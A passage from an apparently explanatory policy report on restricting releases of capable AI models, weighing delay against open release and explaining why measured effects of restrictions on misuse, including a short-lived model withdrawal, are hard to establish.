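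The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders a head start. The two sides still disagree about how much intrusion an extra month of delay is worth, which depends on the threat. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, so even a short delay may help. Vaccines and disease monitoring take longer, which strengthens the case for restricting biological abilities, particularly if developers can remove the relevant training data without losing much else.

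Restriction also requires developers in several countries to cooperate. The June order cut off access to two American models but did not affect Kimi K2.7.

### Evidence of an effect on misuse

In announcing these restrictions, the companies did not report any measured effect on misuse. Anthropic reports how often its new filter blocks one technique, and says testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. These results indicate how strong a barrier is, but not how many people it stopped or how many of them went on to use another model.

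The June withdrawal is also a poor test. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few misusers could have come to depend on it, and misusers could return to the tools they had used the week before. A fall in attacks during those 19 days would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Researchers could learn more by studying what happens after an open-weight model matches one that a company has withheld. If the restriction had been preventing attacks, those that need the withheld ability should soon become more common, unless defenders had used the delay to fix the flaws that such attacks exploit. If attacks did not increase, researchers could not tell from attack counts alone whether the defence had worked or the restriction had never mattered. They would also need to know how many of the flaws defenders had fixed by then, and whether attackers were trying to exploit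 them.
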